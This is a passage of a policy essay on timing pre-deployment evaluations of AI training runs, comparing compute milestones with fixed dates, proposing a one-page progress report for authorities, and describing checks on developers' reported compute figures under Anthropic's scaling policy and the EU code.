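Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied evaluations to compute more directly. It required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations, so a model has four times as much if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

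Suppose the last assessed model used $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the 120-billion-parameter model uses the same methods, it reaches the trigger at $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, on day 65. If better methods make each operation count double, it reaches the trigger at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, on day 33. Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month, so the results would arrive around day 95 in the first case, well after pretraining ends, and around day 63 in the second. The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining but said how to measure it was an open research question.

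If a model in pretraining matched, on the same measure, a model that needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training until that security was ready. A forecast of effective compute could have given staff a likely date for such a pause.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 no longer has a compute trigger. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses for models that are much more capable or pose much greater risks. A 76-day run could begin and end between two regular reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and their triggers may differ.

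### Booking an evaluation

Suppose now that the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model hasn't fixed the number of tokens and will stop when the validation loss stops improving. The developer forecasts that pretraining will end on day 76, and the authority books evaluators for the next 28 days, until day 104. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the average timing error was 24% of the run's true duration. With an error of that size, pretraining would end on day 61 or day 100.

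If the training run ends on day 61, the model waits 15 days for its evaluators, and the developer may be tempted to go ahead without them. If it ends on day 100, the evaluators have nothing to test for 24 days and only four days of their booking left. A team of six would lose about 100 working days in total. To cover both cases, the authority would have to keep the team available for 67 days, from day 61 to day 128, for 28 days of work.

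Many forecasts would be worse, since 24% is an average and comes from small networks. A run of fixed length is much easier to plan for. A fall in uptime from 90% to 80% on day 30 would delay the same evaluation by only six days.

An authority could therefore reserve evaluators provisionally and confirm the dates once the forecast range narrows to a week or two. It would probably have to pay outside evaluators to be on standby, but that should cost less than a month of idle time.

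### A date or a compute milestone

For a test during training, the authority also has to choose what triggers it. Say that it wants to test the 4,000-chip run about three quarters of the way through pretraining. It can choose day 57 or $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which coincide if nothing changes:

| Change on day 30 | Compute on day 57 | Day the run reaches $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
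| None | $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 57 |
| Uptime falls from 90% to 80% | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 60 |
| Developer pauses for two weeks | $5.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 71 |
| Developer adds 4,000 chips | $9.4 \times 10^{24}$, pretraining over since day 53 | 43 |
| Developer extends pretraining by 20% | $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 57 |

A compute milestone is a better trigger for evaluations than a fixed date, with the forecast date used for booking. A fixed date is convenient for the evaluators, but if the run paused, they would test a less trained model than planned, and if the run got twice the chips, they would arrive after pretraining had ended. With a milestone they always test at the same amount of training, but they may have to come two weeks earlier or later than forecast. A latest date is still useful as a backstop, because a run that slows down or stops may take months to reach the milestone while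 staff keep using the model internally.

The milestone for the test should be a number of operations, not a share of the planned total. If the test were due at 75% of pretraining, a developer could move it from day 57 to day 68 just by announcing a 20% extension.

Models trained with equal compute can differ in quality. A model tested just before the learning rate's final decline can look weaker than it will be a week later. The authority should know when the decline starts, and test again after it ends if the first results were close to a danger level.

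### What a progress report could contain

The report an authority needs could fit on one page. This is a proposal, not an existing form, filled in here for day 30 of the 4,000-chip run with its post-training included:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stages covered | Pretraining (under way) and post-training (planned) |
| Work done | 39% of planned pretraining |
| Compute so far | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, excluding repeated steps |
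| Total compute | $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 90% range $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.22 \times 10^{25}$ |
| End of pretraining | Day 76, 90% range day 69 to day 91 |
| Next test | At $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, expected on day 57 |
| Assumptions | 13 trillion tokens, 4,000 chips, 40% utilisation, 90% uptime, no pauses |

The ranges cover the scenarios in the section on human decisions, from a run cut short by 10% to one extended by 20%. The remaining 10% covers other outcomes, such as a pause followed by an extension.

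With monthly reporting, the authority would receive two or three reports during a run of this length. Between reports, the developer should send an update within five business days if the end date moves by more than ten days, if the expected total compute changes by more than 10% or crosses a legal threshold, or if the developer adds a training stage. Under these rules, the fall in uptime to 80% wouldn't require an update, but a two-week pause or 4,000 extra chips would.

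Most entries would take little extra work for developers who already track actual and expected compute under the EU guidelines. Companies could try the format before any law requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the EU guidelines encourage informal cooperation with the AI Office while a model is in training.

### Checking the figures

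An inspector could start by comparing the architecture count of compute with the hardware count. A gap well above 10%, more than Beam or Apertus showed, would need an explanation. But this check is weak if the developer supplies the utilisation figure, because the developer can choose one that makes the counts agree.

Developers would find it harder to adjust records that other companies keep, such as cloud bills, chip delivery records and electricity meter readings. At 1.27 kW each, 4,000 H100s use at most 3.7 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If the meter for that part of the site shows 7 gigawatt-hours, the developer has to explain what else was running.

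The developer could also rewrite its log before an inspection. Officials could detect this if the developer sent them a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents. Officials could also pick two saved checkpoints and have the developer repeat the training steps between them. The result should nearly match the second checkpoint, and the time taken would show whether the reported speed is plausible. None of these checks would reveal a run on undeclared chips.

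Inspectors can do little if companies haven't kept their training logs. Anthropic plans to collect and keep logs of all its critical AI-development activities, partly to detect security threats. The EU code requires companies to keep certain documents for ten years, but these don't specifically include training logs, so an authority would have to add them.

### Arguments for and against reporting

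Progress reports would mainly help authorities prepare. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code complained that nobody at the AI Office is assigned to watch where the most advanced models are heading, because staff constantly face urgent deadlines. They asked for a foresight unit. Such a unit would need the kind of figures that progress reports provide, though the experts didn't propose the reports themselves.

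Companies have commercial reasons to keep the figures private. Anthropic's policy allows the company to remove trade secrets from its public risk reports and bars outside reviewers from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size. The policy isn't about progress reports, but it shows what a developer wants to protect. A progress report can reveal a model's size indirectly. For example, dividing $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by six times 13 trillion tokens gives 120 billion parameters. Finish dates would also help rivals guess when a release is coming.

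The European Commission's chapter addresses this objection with confidentiality rules. Companies that sign already send the AI Office nearly unredacted reports on their models, including an outline of how they plan to develop the models over the next six months. The rules are a good answer as long as the reports go only to officials who store them securely. A developer could also leave out the token count and report only whether the planned training length has changed, so that a leak would reveal less.

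Developers might also game the estimates, a worry in line with the complaint in Russell's open letter about self-declared figures. A developer could report a low total to avoid a test, split one run into two that each fall just short of the milestone, or give ranges so wide that they are never wrong.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies following the EU code have to define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. The same approach would work for test milestones if they were set before the run and based on all compute used on the model. Officials could also compare old forecasts with the final log. A developer whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time is careless or dishonest, and one whose ranges always span six months isn't telling officials anything useful. Officials shouldn't penalise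 honest errors, though, because developers would respond by widening every range.

The objection about burden comes from experience. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lead drafter of Anthropic's 2026 policy writes that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts".

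That is a good reason to limit full evaluations, but a progress report is only a page of figures from the training log. The EU code also reduces the testing required. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by Siméon Campos, gives the example of a company that trains three models at once. If the company shows that the most capable model is safe and protects the other two in similar ways, it has very little left to do for those two.

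The most serious objection is that neither compute nor loss measures danger well. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. The experts who drafted the code doubt that the current threshold will continue to identify the most advanced models, and want the Commission to consider measures based on capabilities. Loss is also an imperfect proxy, because two models with equal loss can have different capabilities.

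Even so, an authority can use compute to decide when to test a model, and use the test results to judge whether it is dangerous. But it can't rely on compute alone, because a model can become more capable after training through new tools or more computing time per answer. Anthropic counted such gains in months because it had no way to convert them into compute. Changes in how people use the model would have to trigger tests for these gains, and a training-run forecast doesn't cover those changes.
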